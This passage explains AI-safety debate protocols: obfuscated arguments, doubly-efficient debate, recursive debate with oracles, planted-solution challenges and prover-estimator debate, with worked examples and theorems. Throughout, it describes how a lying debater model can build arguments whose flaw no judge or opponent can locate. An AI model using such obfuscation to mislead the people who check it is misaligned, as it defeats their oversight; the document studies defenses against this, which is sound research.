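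### When an honest argument looks the same

Judges cannot simply reject every long argument in which a few errors would be fatal, because some of those arguments are honest. Barnes and Christiano set out the conditions under which they could see no way for a judge to tell the two apart:

| | Obfuscated argument for a false answer | Long honest argument for a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The answer is false | The answer is true |
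| Flaws in the argument | A few, which make it invalid | None, but a few would make it invalid |
| Searching at random | Unlikely to find a flaw | Unlikely to find a flaw if there were one |
| What the opponent tells the judge | There is a flaw, but I can't say where | There is a flaw, but I can't say where |
| A step that the judge checks | Almost always correct | Always correct |

The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. Otherwise, the opponent's failure to produce a flaw would count as evidence for the argument. The honest debater may fail to convince the judge because the opponent would have missed the flaw, because the honest debater does not know whether the opponent would have found it, or because it knows but cannot explain how it knows.

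Checking steps barely helps under these conditions. Suppose an argument has 1,024 leaves, and the judge thinks it equally likely that the argument is honest or that it has one false leaf. The judge then checks 50 leaves at random and finds them all correct. An honest argument always passes this test, and one with a false leaf passes it 95% of the time, so the judge should be only about 51% confident that the argument is honest.

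Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that might reveal an obfuscated argument. One is that the argument does not follow the reasoning that led the debater to its own belief. But an honest debater often cannot give its real reasoning either, because it used shortcuts and intuitions that it now has to spell out for the judge. Judges also cannot rely on an argument's length or on how much depends on each step, since honest arguments may also be long and may also fail if any one of many claims is wrong.

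The same difficulty affects iterated amplification, a related method that has no opposing debater. In it, a model answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and combining the answers. Replying to a reader, Barnes said that the equivalent problem is a split that includes questions the model does not know how to answer. Nobody can always tell a split that leads to a wrong answer from one that leads to a right answer without working through the entire tree of smaller questions.

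### Could the honest debater warn the judge?

In the factoring case, the honest debater can reply to the judge that factoring is a notoriously hard problem, so nobody should expect it to name the right interval. It can add that a mistake in a short proof about primality testing would be easy to find, so the liar's failure to find one is good evidence that the proof has no mistake. Filan raised a version of this point, and Barnes agreed that it works in this case. Barnes and Christiano also thought that judges could learn to recognise and reject arguments that rely on a known hard problem.

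Barnes argued that a liar can make a series of confusing claims about physics, at least one of which must be wrong, and keep supporting each with more claims of the same kind. The liar does not need a known hard problem, so the honest debater has no established result to cite to show that finding the error is infeasible. Even in mathematics, where Kapranov and Voevodsky's flawed proof stood for years, failing to find a mistake can be weak evidence that none exists.

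Another reader proposed that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the liar had built the argument so that nobody could find the flaw. Barnes called this the obvious next step. An expert may well find an obfuscated argument suspicious, but this only helps if the expert can explain why to the judge. Often the suspicion comes from having worked through many physics problems, until one way of setting them up feels messy and another feels clean. Barnes might notice that a mechanics argument about forces was suspicious because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics. A lay judge is in that position with most subjects.

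The honest debater could try to prove that its intuition is reliable. If it learned from many examples that energy arguments usually work better, it could claim that this held in each half of the examples and invite the liar to challenge the claim about either half. But as Barnes pointed out to Filan, an efficient model will not have stored how well each rule of thumb did on each example. The debate about whether the argument is suspicious would become another very long argument that neither debater can search.

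## When does an honest debater not need to search?

The factoring trick and the recipe in logic both work because the liar never has to write out the whole argument. If the rules make the liar write out every step, the honest debater can check the steps one by one until it finds the wrong one.

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this idea to questions that a person with enough time could settle by reading a complete argument. Their motivating example is a language model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so somebody has to check every passage, but lawyers cannot read a whole contract each time the model needs a training example. An AI debater can read it all and choose the sentence a lawyer should check.

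### How to measure the cost of a debate

Alice argues that the answer to a question is "yes", and Bob argues "no". Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a set of debate rules by how much time an honest debater and the judge each need, and how many questions the judge asks people.

A debate is doubly efficient if both the honest debater and the judge are fast. The honest debater must finish in polynomial time. The judge's time may grow at most in proportion to the length of the problem and the length of a single query to a person. The number of queries must grow more slowly than the problem does, and ideally it should not grow at all. Unlike the 2018 theory, this definition rules out protocols in which the honest debater can win only by searching through every possible solution.

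### Writing out every step

In the simplest version, the debaters and the judge all know a procedure that would answer the question, and some of its steps require a person's opinion. Alice claims that the procedure ends in "yes".

1. Alice writes out the transcript, with the result of every step, including the answer she predicts for each question to a person.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that it depends on.
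3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

For example, the procedure might go through five studies, ask whether each has a clear flaw, keep a running count of the sound ones, and answer "yes" if at least four are sound. Suppose people would find flaws in the first and fourth. The count should then go 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, and the answer is "no". To reach "yes", Alice has to call a flawed study sound, add wrongly, or write "yes" after a count of three. Bob runs the same procedure and names the first entry where her transcript differs from his. If that entry is about a study, the judge asks a person about that study, but the judge can check a sum alone.

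The first entry that differs must be a wrong step, because every entry before it is correct. If Alice is honest, every entry is correct, and she wins whichever entry Bob names.

Unlimited computing power does not help the liar. She can choose among all possible false transcripts, but each contains a wrong step, because a transcript with only correct steps ends in the correct answer. Whichever she chooses, Bob makes the same single pass through it. Unlike in the formula game, he only has to follow a procedure he already knows and compare the results.

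These rules also prevent the factoring trick. Suppose the agreed procedure is a deterministic polynomial-time test for primality, and the liar claims that a product of two large primes is prime. Her transcript has to record the steps of the test, so she cannot offer intervals that supposedly contain no factor. The test outputs "composite" when run correctly, so her transcript contains a wrong step. Bob finds that step by running the test himself, and he wins without learning the factors.

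### A transcript of a million steps

Alice's transcript is short enough for Bob to go through, unlike the exponentially large table in the 2019 version. The judge saves time only by not reading the whole transcript, so the rules allow cross-examination and let the judge look up selected entries. Removing the earlier messages from a language model's context is enough to make a separate copy of a debater.

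Suppose the procedure takes T steps and a query to a person is l bits long. By the theorem for this protocol, the honest debater runs in time O(T log T), meaning at most some fixed multiple of T log T, and the judge runs in time O(l log T), with a constant number of human queries. The logarithm comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript, which both the debaters and the judge have to do.

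In a transcript of a million steps, a position takes 20 bits, so the honest debater does about 20 million elementary operations, up to a constant factor. If a query is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, the judge looks up about 1,000 bits, whose positions take up another 20,000. A person answers one question instead of as many as a million. At a minute each, a million answers would take one person about eight years of full-time work. For a trillion steps, each position takes 40 bits, and a person still answers only one question. (The 23-bit check that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later described for a circuit of a million gates works in the same way, and Bob only has to evaluate each gate once.)

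Without cross-examination, the judge has to read everything the debaters send, so Alice cannot send the whole transcript. Instead, she gives the state at the halfway point, and the debaters keep halving the disputed part of the transcript, as in the 2019 work at OpenAI. If the procedure uses S bits of memory, the honest debater's time is again O(T log T), the judge's is O(S log T), and the number of human queries is again constant. For a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, the debate takes about 20 rounds, and the judge reads about 200,000 bits.

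Bob can find the wrong part without guessing, unlike in the factoring debate. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, he runs both halves in each round and compares the results with Alice's. That takes a million steps in the first round, half a million in the next, and fewer than two million in total.

### When people give different answers

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by picking a person at random for each query, so each question has some probability of getting a "yes". Alice then has to state these probabilities, and small errors in them can add up over a long computation.

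A procedure's *Lipschitz constant*, K, limits how much small errors in the answers to its questions can add up. If the probability of "yes" changes by at most some small amount for every question, the probability that the procedure ends in "yes" changes by less than K times that amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare taking the mean of a population's answers with asking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. With 1,000 people, reporting the answer of one person picked at random, who says "yes" with a probability equal to the mean, has a K of about 1, while reporting whether the number of "yes" answers is odd has a K of about 1,000. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being flipped, the odd-or-even report is wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that computing such a fragile result accurately is hardly meaningful, since estimates of what people would say always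 contain small errors.

The debate now goes through the computation one entry at a time. Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1. She and Bob then each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The entry is 1 if the fractional part of the sum of their numbers is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise. That fractional part is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as one of them picks at random, so a liar cannot control it. At any point Bob can stop the debate by disputing Alice's probability. The judge then collects many answers to that one question and rules against Alice if her probability is too far off. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

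In the caffeine review from the beginning, for example, the researcher plans to search the literature and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks and have no clear methodological flaw. The next steps are to pool the results in a statistical model and look for reasons why the studies differ. Alice carries out the plan, quoting from the studies to justify her choices. Suppose she leaves out a study and states that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge sends the study to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%; otherwise Bob wins.

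With these rules the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this further, to about 98% after 101 debates. The costs of the three protocols are:

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, where the judge reads everything | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
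| Full transcript with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Full transcript, uncertain human answers | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The number of questions in the last row does not depend on the length of the transcript, but the constants in the proof are very large. When K is 1, "close enough" means within about 0.17 percentage points, and the judge collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. For a million-step transcript, that is 20 times as many answers as asking one person about every step. When K is 10, the judge collects about 2 billion answers. The constants are barely optimized, so a practical version might need far fewer.

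The condition on K suits the caffeine review better than the contract. In a review that pools 40 studies, one misjudged study usually makes little difference. But if a contract is acceptable only when all of its 1,000 passages are right, small doubts about each passage add up, and K is about 1,000. The formula then requires about 20 trillion answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the theorem saves a meaningful amount of effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is also 1,000 for a million steps. For contracts, the constant number of queries is therefore realistic only if people would answer nearly every question the same way.

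The theorem for uncertain answers has a computer-checked proof in the language Lean. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* covers the protocol's correctness and the number of queries each player makes, but not memory use or other kinds of computing time. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step".

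### Whoever makes the claim must supply the proof

Often nobody has a procedure for answering a question, but people could check a solution if they had one. A small change to the rules covers these cases. Alice first writes down a proposed solution, called a witness, and then a transcript of the procedure that checks it. Bob and the judge proceed as before, with about the same amount of work.

If Alice's claim is false, no witness passes the check, so any transcript she writes contains a wrong step, and Bob finds it in one pass. If her claim is true, she wins as long as she has a witness. The theorem assumes she has one, and its time limit doesn't include the time needed to find it.

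In the caffeine example, the researcher might ask only whether caffeine improves learning, without giving a plan. Alice then has to come up with a plan and a step-by-step justification for it, which together are the witness. The checking procedure goes through every step of the plan and its justification, then carries out the plan.

So Alice has to find a proof, but Bob never has to find a disproof. For claims about bugs, the work is divided as follows:

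| | Alice claims "this program has a bug" | Alice claims "this program has no bug" |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice must find | An input on which the program fails | A proof that it works on every input |
| What Bob must do if the claim is false | Run the program on her input and find the wrong step in her transcript | Read her proof and find the wrong step |
| What Bob does not have to find | A proof that the program works | The bug |
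| If Alice knows no short proof of her claim | She loses, even if there is a bug | She loses, even if there is no bug |

This changes the outcome for the program that crashes on one input in a trillion. A liar who says it never crashes now has to write a proof. Because the claim is false, the proof contains a wrong step, and Bob can win by finding that step without learning which input causes the crash.

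But an honest Alice may now lose when she defends a true claim. Suppose a program never crashes, and she can run it but not see inside it. Her only proof is a record of every possible run, which she could never finish for 80-bit inputs, so she has to give up. She would also lose if she claimed that the program has a bug, because no input makes it crash. Holding one debate on each claim would therefore not settle whether the program can crash.

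If Bob is honest and able, a win for Alice is good evidence that her claim is true, while a loss may mean only that she had no proof. The judge therefore knows which verdicts to trust, unlike in the formula game with bounded debaters. If wrongly approving a program would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it, the side that wants to release the program should have to claim and prove that it has no bug. The judge would then reject many sound programs, because nobody has written complete proofs for them.

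Alice may also have to reveal her proof to the other side. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers an AI that uses an employee's medical records to argue that the employee is fit to work at heights. The records are the witness, and a physician's judgment is the oracle. The paper proves that for some problems with a black-box oracle, no debate can keep the witness secret, even if the opponent and the judge follow the rules. To check an oracle's answer, the judge has to ask it the same question, which may contain the witness.

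### What the debaters must be able to do

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They study rules for a single prover instead, though no such rules work for every computation when the judge is a black box. The theorems on doubly-efficient debate do not require equal ability, because the honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, but they do require an honest debater. During training, people answer the judge's questions. After training, debates run without people, and the system trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Bob has learned to let her lies pass, or shares her blind spots, the system accepts a false answer.

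The theorems show that in each debate, the side with the correct answer has a feasible strategy that earns a higher expected score than its opponent, whatever the opponent does. They do not show that training will find this strategy.

Honesty here also means agreement with what people would say, so if people would misjudge a step, the rules reproduce their mistake. In their slides on the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

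The debaters must also predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may overestimate AI systems' abilities. Suppose every step of a million-step transcript needs a human answer, each step has a definite answer, and an honest Alice predicts each one with 99.999% accuracy. She will make about ten mistakes, and her chance of making none is about one in 22,000. A dishonest Bob wins if he spots one of them.

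An honest Bob has a similar problem. If Alice lies about a single step and he is also 99.999% accurate, he will disagree with about 11 of her entries, ten because of his own mistakes. He can name only one, so unless he can tell which of his predictions are least reliable, his chance of naming the lie is about one in 11. The version for uncertain answers tolerates tiny errors in every probability, but a debater can still lose because of a large error at a single step. The paper also leaves open whether approximately correct predictions are enough.

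Reading every step helps Bob only if he can judge the steps. He could read all the claims that the recipe for defending a false statement produces after 20 doublings, but he would not recognise the false one. The theorems rule out such arguments by assuming that the oracle has an answer, or at least a probability, for every question and that both debaters can work it out.

The most restrictive requirement is that somebody has to write out the full argument in steps that people can judge. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that bounded debaters are reliable only for arguments short enough to write down, and doubly-efficient debate has the same limit. But it greatly reduces the human effort required and comes with a proof that the honest side can win.

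Some arguments are too long to write out even when an AI can reach the answer quickly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a language model that has learned efficient rules of thumb from its training data. An argument for its answer that people could check might be about as long as the entire dataset. On a standard assumption about computation, the checkable argument is only polynomially longer than the AI's own computation, but that can still be too long. If the AI needs a million steps and the checkable argument needs a million squared, writing it out at a million steps per second takes about 12 days. If the argument needs a million cubed, it takes about 32,000 years. The debaters could avoid this work by expanding only the steps they dispute, but the liar could then again use an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

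## Can the honest debater make the liar show that its subclaims are solvable?

In a *recursive debate*, the debaters expand only the steps they dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with code review. Without recursion, a coder must write out the full argument, documenting how and why every piece of the program works in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, the coder explains only the parts that the reviewer disputes.

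### An oracle for what the debaters know

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* studies such debates by adding a second oracle to the theory. The first oracle, H, stands for human judgment. The second, D, stands for everything the debaters can answer with the rules of thumb they learned in training. Either oracle may return yes, no or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and possibly others.

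A program that consults only H can reproduce D's answer to any query of length n in about c(n) steps, where c is the cost function. People could therefore check any of D's answers, but they might need many small steps.

Suppose Alice's argument takes t steps, each step asks D a query of length t, and the cost of translating a query is proportional to its length. Written out in steps that people can judge, the whole argument takes about t² steps. A debate with two levels avoids most of this work:

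1. Alice writes out her t steps, including the answers she attributes to D.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes out the human-checkable version of that step.
4. Bob names one wrong step in this second transcript.
5. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

Alice writes about 2t steps, so if t is a million, she writes two million steps instead of a trillion. The same idea extends to a series of oracles, each of which a program can reproduce by consulting the next weaker one. If each translation takes as few steps as the one in the example, a debate with k levels takes about k × t steps, while the full argument takes about t^k. With ten steps at each of 100 levels, the full argument would have 10^100 steps, but the debaters would write only about a thousand of them.

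These savings depend on Bob naming the right step in the first round. He can do this in doubly-efficient debate because he can work out every step himself. Here, Alice can fill her argument with queries for which D returns "I don't know" and assert a yes or a no for each one. In the worst case, as in the factoring debate, exactly one of her answers is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob would have to expand all t steps to be sure of finding it, which again takes t² steps.

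If the model is read literally, Bob can easily avoid the problem. The program that reproduces D must also return "I don't know" for these queries, so Alice could not write a correct transcript ending in "yes" or "no" for any of them. The problem arises when each query has a true answer that D cannot work out, and Alice may defend her answer with any breakdown that would prove it. This is the case when a liar splits a range of numbers into intervals.

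### Choosing subclaims at random

Bob can always pick a subclaim at random. Suppose Alice splits each claim into q subclaims, only one of which is false, and the debate goes d levels deep. Bob has a 1/q chance of picking the false subclaim at each level, so his chance of reaching the flaw is 1/q^d. With five subclaims at each of five levels, that is one in 3,125.

A tree of that size has 3,125 claims at the bottom, so Bob does no better than picking one at random. Rearranging the argument into fewer levels with more subclaims at each would not change his chance if the number of claims at the bottom stayed the same. Repeating the debate helps slowly. Bob has about a 63% chance of reaching the flaw at least once in 3,125 debates, and he needs about 9,400 debates for a 95% chance.

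This is a poor basis for training, because against an opponent who picks at random, an honest Alice wins every debate and a lying Alice wins 99.97% of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Bob would need about q^d training debates, on average, to catch a single flaw. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree by asking a person one question, but the debaters would still need time proportional to q^d, which is infeasible in most cases.

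Bob's odds improve quickly as the number of wrong subclaims in each split increases. If a false claim always had at least two wrong subclaims out of five, his chance over five levels would be at least 32 in 3,125, or about one in 98. But the liar chooses how to split the claims, and would choose splits with only one wrong subclaim.

### A problem with a planted solution

The second half of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a different use of Bob's turn. He cannot find Alice's false answer, but he may be able to show that she could not have known any of her answers. To do this, he makes up a similar problem whose solution he already knows and asks her to solve it.

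In the factoring debate, Bob multiplies two large primes of his own and shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. He picks an interval that contains one of the primes and asks the copy whether the interval contains a factor. If the copy says it doesn't, Bob can switch the debate from the original question to this one. Alice then has to defend her answer by dividing the interval into smaller ones, and Bob knows which of them contains his prime, so he no longer has to guess at any level.

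For the method to work in general, Bob's questions must meet two conditions:

- Bob can generate a query together with a witness that lets him answer it efficiently, even though D returns "I don't know".
- Alice cannot distinguish such queries from those that really come up in the debate.

The post calls these queries *trapdoor instances*. The first condition defines planting a solution. The second defines a "related" problem as one that a debater with Alice's computing power can't distinguish from a random draw from the problems in the actual debate. Bob therefore has to choose his primes in the same way as whoever made the original number. If his are shorter, or unusually close together, the copy may recognise the challenge and truthfully answer "I don't know".

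If the copy does answer "I don't know", Bob must return to the original transcript and name a step, as before.

### Two hash puzzles

Whether Bob can plant a solution may depend on a small detail of the problem. The post illustrates this with a cryptographic hash function, for which the best known way to find an input that produces a given output is to try inputs one after another.

In the first puzzle, the solver receives a random string x and must find a string w such that hashing x and w together gives a fixed output, such as all zeros. Some cryptographic systems use puzzles like this to prove that a computer has done a certain amount of work. Checking a solution takes one hash. But if Alice's argument depends on which of these puzzles have solutions, Bob cannot challenge her. He would need a puzzle and its solution, and finding even one such pair takes as much work as the puzzle is meant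 to prove.

In the second puzzle, the solver receives x and a target y, both random, and has to find a w for which the hash of x and w is y. This puzzle is as hard to solve as the first, but Bob can plant a solution with a single hash. He picks x and w at random, computes their hash, and uses the result as y. Without w, nobody can feasibly tell his pair of x and y from a random one.

One possible explanation is that Bob can choose the output last in the second puzzle. The same freedom lets him plant solutions in several other well-known problems. To hide a group of people who all know each other in a large random network, he picks the group, then adds the missing connections. To make a logical formula with a known solution, he picks the true/false values, then places each "not" so that those values make the formula true.

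For an arbitrary checking procedure, Bob can still pick a problem and a candidate solution first and then compute the output. But his problems may not look like real ones, because their outputs may follow a different pattern from those in the debate. It is unclear how he should choose his inputs to prevent this.

The post also considers an assumption that would always let Bob plant a solution. The assumption is that whenever a checking procedure comes up in debates, the opposite procedure, which accepts exactly what the first rejects, comes up roughly as often. Bob can then pick any problem and any candidate solution, and pose the problem with whichever of the two procedures accepts the candidate, so that he already has a solution.

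But this assumption requires too much of the debaters. A computer can quickly find out whether a network has a route between two points that visits no point twice and is no longer than a given length. The opposite procedure accepts routes that are longer than that length, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Debaters who can find short routes would therefore also have to decide whether long ones exist, which is believed to be infeasible in general.

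### What if Alice says "I don't know"?

A commenter on the post asked why Alice's copy would not answer "I don't know" to every challenge. The rules do not penalize this answer, and the factoring example shows why penalizing it would be hard.

Suppose the number in the original debate really is prime, and an honest Alice claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. She can answer every question about the intervals, because a primality test rules out a factor in any of them. A dishonest Bob then challenges her copy with a product of two primes. The copy runs the test and learns that the new number is composite, but cannot tell which interval contains a factor. Its honest answer is "I don't know," and Alice should not lose because of it.

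Suppose the original number is composite and Alice is lying. Her copy can give the same answer to the same challenge, so Bob has to guess again. To count the answer against her, the judge would have to know that the planted number is as hard to deal with as the original. In this example, that means knowing whether the original number is composite, which is the question under debate.

The reply to the commenter accepted that the protocol lacked an argument that the similar problems are related in difficulty to the original one. With such an argument, Alice repeatedly answering "I don't know" to the similar problems would be evidence that she could not reliably know the answer to the original. Nobody knew how to state this assumption in a plausible and useful form, so the protocol has no proof that it works, and the challenge catches only a liar whose copy bluffs.

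The same commenter noted that Alice might also recognise a challenge if she knows the factors of the original number, because a copy that did not know the factors of a new number would notice the difference. The theory mostly excludes this case by giving both debaters the same knowledge. A reader of a later post, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones. He expects that Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob if Bob can also see her thoughts or her context, but this would fail if she were a much stronger model.

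Another comment on the 2024 post suggested looking for limits on what a liar can build. An obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many subclaims. This is easy with factors but might be recognisably hard in most subjects. Someone who lied about a translation, for example, might soon contradict themselves. The reply was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common, because whenever the task is to find the best of something, Alice can offer her best so far, knowing that more work would find something better. In most such cases Bob can win if he gets more computing time, so one remedy is to check whether the answer depends on which debater has more. This doesn't work for factoring, because there is nothing between having no factor and having one, and a little extra time gets Bob no closer. Someone would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with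 further structure that Bob can exploit, such as a way to plant solutions.

Researchers have kept the aim of the challenge after giving up the protocol. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes still hoped for rules that could tell whether the debaters would know where an argument's flaw was, if it had one. Such rules would let judges trust some long, honest arguments in which a single error would be fatal. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for protocols that restore counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscated arguments. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still listed as an open question whether Bob could take advantage of Alice's computational limits. The protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving presented in 2025 uses no planted problems, and Bob gives probabilities instead of the location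 of the flaw.

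## Can an honest debater win without finding the flaw?

In the debates described so far, Bob beats a false claim by leading the judge to a wrong step, and he usually loses if he cannot tell where it is. *Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first posted in June 2025 and revised in July 2026, does not require Bob to find the wrong step. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and earns points by showing that Bob's probability for it was wrong. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, Alice cannot tell which probability to attack, and Bob wins.

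### How a round works

Alice begins by answering the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then gives yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the result matches her answer. Each round after that has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
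3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. The *aggregator*, a rule agreed in advance such as AND or a majority vote, turns these marks into an answer to the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", her reward is this answer minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", it is the earlier probability minus the answer. "About right" earns nothing.
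5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's probability for it carries over.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round the claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's answer replaces the one drawn from Bob's probabilities. The rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice can win back anything she lost in earlier rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply these rules to their example of a pull request, a proposed change to a program. Suppose Alice claims that her change works, and Bob gives this a probability of 70%, which Alice says is too low. She offers three sets of tests, and the aggregator is a majority vote, so the claim holds if at least two of the sets are sound evidence. Bob reads them and gives each set a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, which implies a 97.2% chance that at least two are sound. This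 contradicts his original estimate of 70%, and Alice gains the difference, 0.272 on average, before scaling.

Bob could have avoided this loss by assigning each set about 64%, which gives the majority a probability of 70%. But if the tests are good, Alice can then pick one set, say that 64% is too low, and defend that claim with smaller ones. Bob then loses either by contradicting himself or, if he keeps his probabilities consistent at every step, by eventually giving too low a probability to something the judge can check, such as the version number of a library.

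Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a bad pull request that leads to a different result. It puts all the logic for a task into a single giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but whoever wrote it probably does not know where they are either. Under the earlier rules, a reviewer had to find a bug. Here Bob can give low probabilities to the claims that the function's parts work, and Alice cannot reliably say which of his probabilities is unreasonable.

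### Five intervals and one factor

The factoring trick shows why the liar no longer gains by lying. Bob knows from the Miller–Rabin test that Alice's number is composite, so he gives her claim that it is prime a probability of 0%. She splits the range of possible factors into five intervals, one of which contains a factor, and claims of each interval that it contains none. If each interval seems equally likely to both debaters to be the one with the factor, Bob gives each of her five subclaims an 80% chance of being true.

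Bob also has to say how the subclaims depend on one another. If he treated them as independent, the probability that all five are true would be about 33%. This would contradict his earlier 0%, and Alice would profit by saying that 0% was too low. So he states that exactly one subclaim is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the five. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 description, he does this with conditional probabilities. He gives the first subclaim 80%, and the second 75% if the first is true. He gives the third, fourth and fifth 67%, 50% and 0%, each on the condition that all the earlier ones are true.

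Alice now picks an interval. If the judge could check it straight away, her rewards would be as follows:

| What Alice says about Bob's 80% | No factor in the interval (4 times in 5) | Factor in the interval (1 time in 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Gains 0.2 | Loses 0.8 | 0 |
| Too high | Loses 0.2 | Gains 0.8 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the interval again does not help Alice. Bob gives each of the smaller intervals a 96% chance of containing no factor, and after five levels he gives 99.968%. As when Bob picked subclaims at random, Alice can come out ahead in 3,124 out of 3,125 debates. She does this by saying "too low" at the end, but gains only 0.00032 points each time. In the remaining debate she loses 0.99968 points, which cancels her gains. The rules work because debates are scored in points, and Alice earns almost nothing from a lie that almost always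 survives if Bob expected it to survive.

If Alice knew more than Bob, for example that the factor was in the third interval, she could choose that interval, say that 80% was too high and gain 0.8. The theory deals with this by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy. If he can find out that she would attack the third interval and that such attacks by her tend to succeed, he can lower his probability for that interval before she attacks.

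### The soundness theorem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works against any strategy Alice might use, including strategies based on partial information. For every strategy in the class available to Alice, there is a strategy for Bob that guarantees:

Alice's average payoff ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here d is the number of levels, and ρ measures how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect a conclusion. The margin η can be as small as one likes, but a smaller margin may require a larger circuit for Bob's strategy. The circuit has size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question, and each gate may call Alice's strategy once. Bob's work is therefore measured relative to Alice's. If her strategy takes a million steps to run, each of his calls to it also takes a million steps.

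The first term comes from the reward at the start of the debate, 1/ρ^(d+1). The theorem implies that lying in later rounds can add at most η to Alice's average payoff. If ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels, the starting reward is 1/256, or about 0.0039. An honest Alice who can defend all her answers earns at least this much, provided her arguments meet conditions that Bob's guarantee does not require. An Alice who lies about a fifth of the questions can earn at most 0.0031 plus η. Her maximum is therefore below the honest Alice's minimum only if η is below about 0.0008.

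Bob's guarantee holds even if Alice splits an easy question into subclaims that neither debater can answer.

### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

The proof uses an idea from cryptography and complexity theory. Two sources of data are *computationally indistinguishable* if no observer with limited computing power can tell them apart much better than by guessing. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to predictions about one-time events, such as whether a particular patient survives for five years.

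They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes attached. The outcomes are either what really happened or random draws from the program's predictions. For example, a patient with a predicted 70% chance of survival is marked as a survivor in 70% of the draws. The program passes if the board cannot tell which kind of file it has. More exactly, each test the board might apply must give a "yes" equally often on both kinds, within a margin ε.

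A program can pass this audit and still be wrong about every patient. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. Then nobody can use the files to refute a program that predicts 50% for everyone. Similarly, Bob's 80% in the factoring debate is never the true answer, because each interval either contains a factor or does not, but Alice has no test that shows the error.

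Dwork and colleagues prove that if the board's tests are circuits of size s, some program of size O(s/ε²) passes them. This bound does not depend on how complicated the real process is, so a small program can pass even if working out the patients' true fates would take exponential time. For the same reason, Bob can be small even when the true answers to Alice's subclaims are too hard to compute.

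Dwork and colleagues show that when the board sees each patient's predicted probability along with the outcome, passing the audit is closely equivalent to *multi-calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% forecast. Multi-calibration requires this within every group that the observer can pick out. In a debate, it would mean that if Alice chose some of the subclaims to which Bob gives 80% and attacked them as "too low", about 80% of the ones she chose would be true, so her attacks would earn nothing on average.

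If the board could also run the program on patients of its own choosing, passing would be much harder. In Dwork and colleagues' construction for this case, the program's size grows exponentially in 1/ε², and they prove, under plausible assumptions, that no construction can keep it polynomial in general. In prover-estimator debate, Alice sees Bob's probabilities only for the subclaims she has put to him. Bob's greater computing power also protects him. His strategy may call on hers many times, so a strategy limited to the size of hers usually can't simulate his.

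### From indistinguishability to Alice's payoff

In the debate, Alice takes the place of the medical board, and the true answers that of the patients' real outcomes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose Bob's probabilities so that no test that calls Alice's strategy only a few times can distinguish these probabilities from the true answers by a margin of δ or more.

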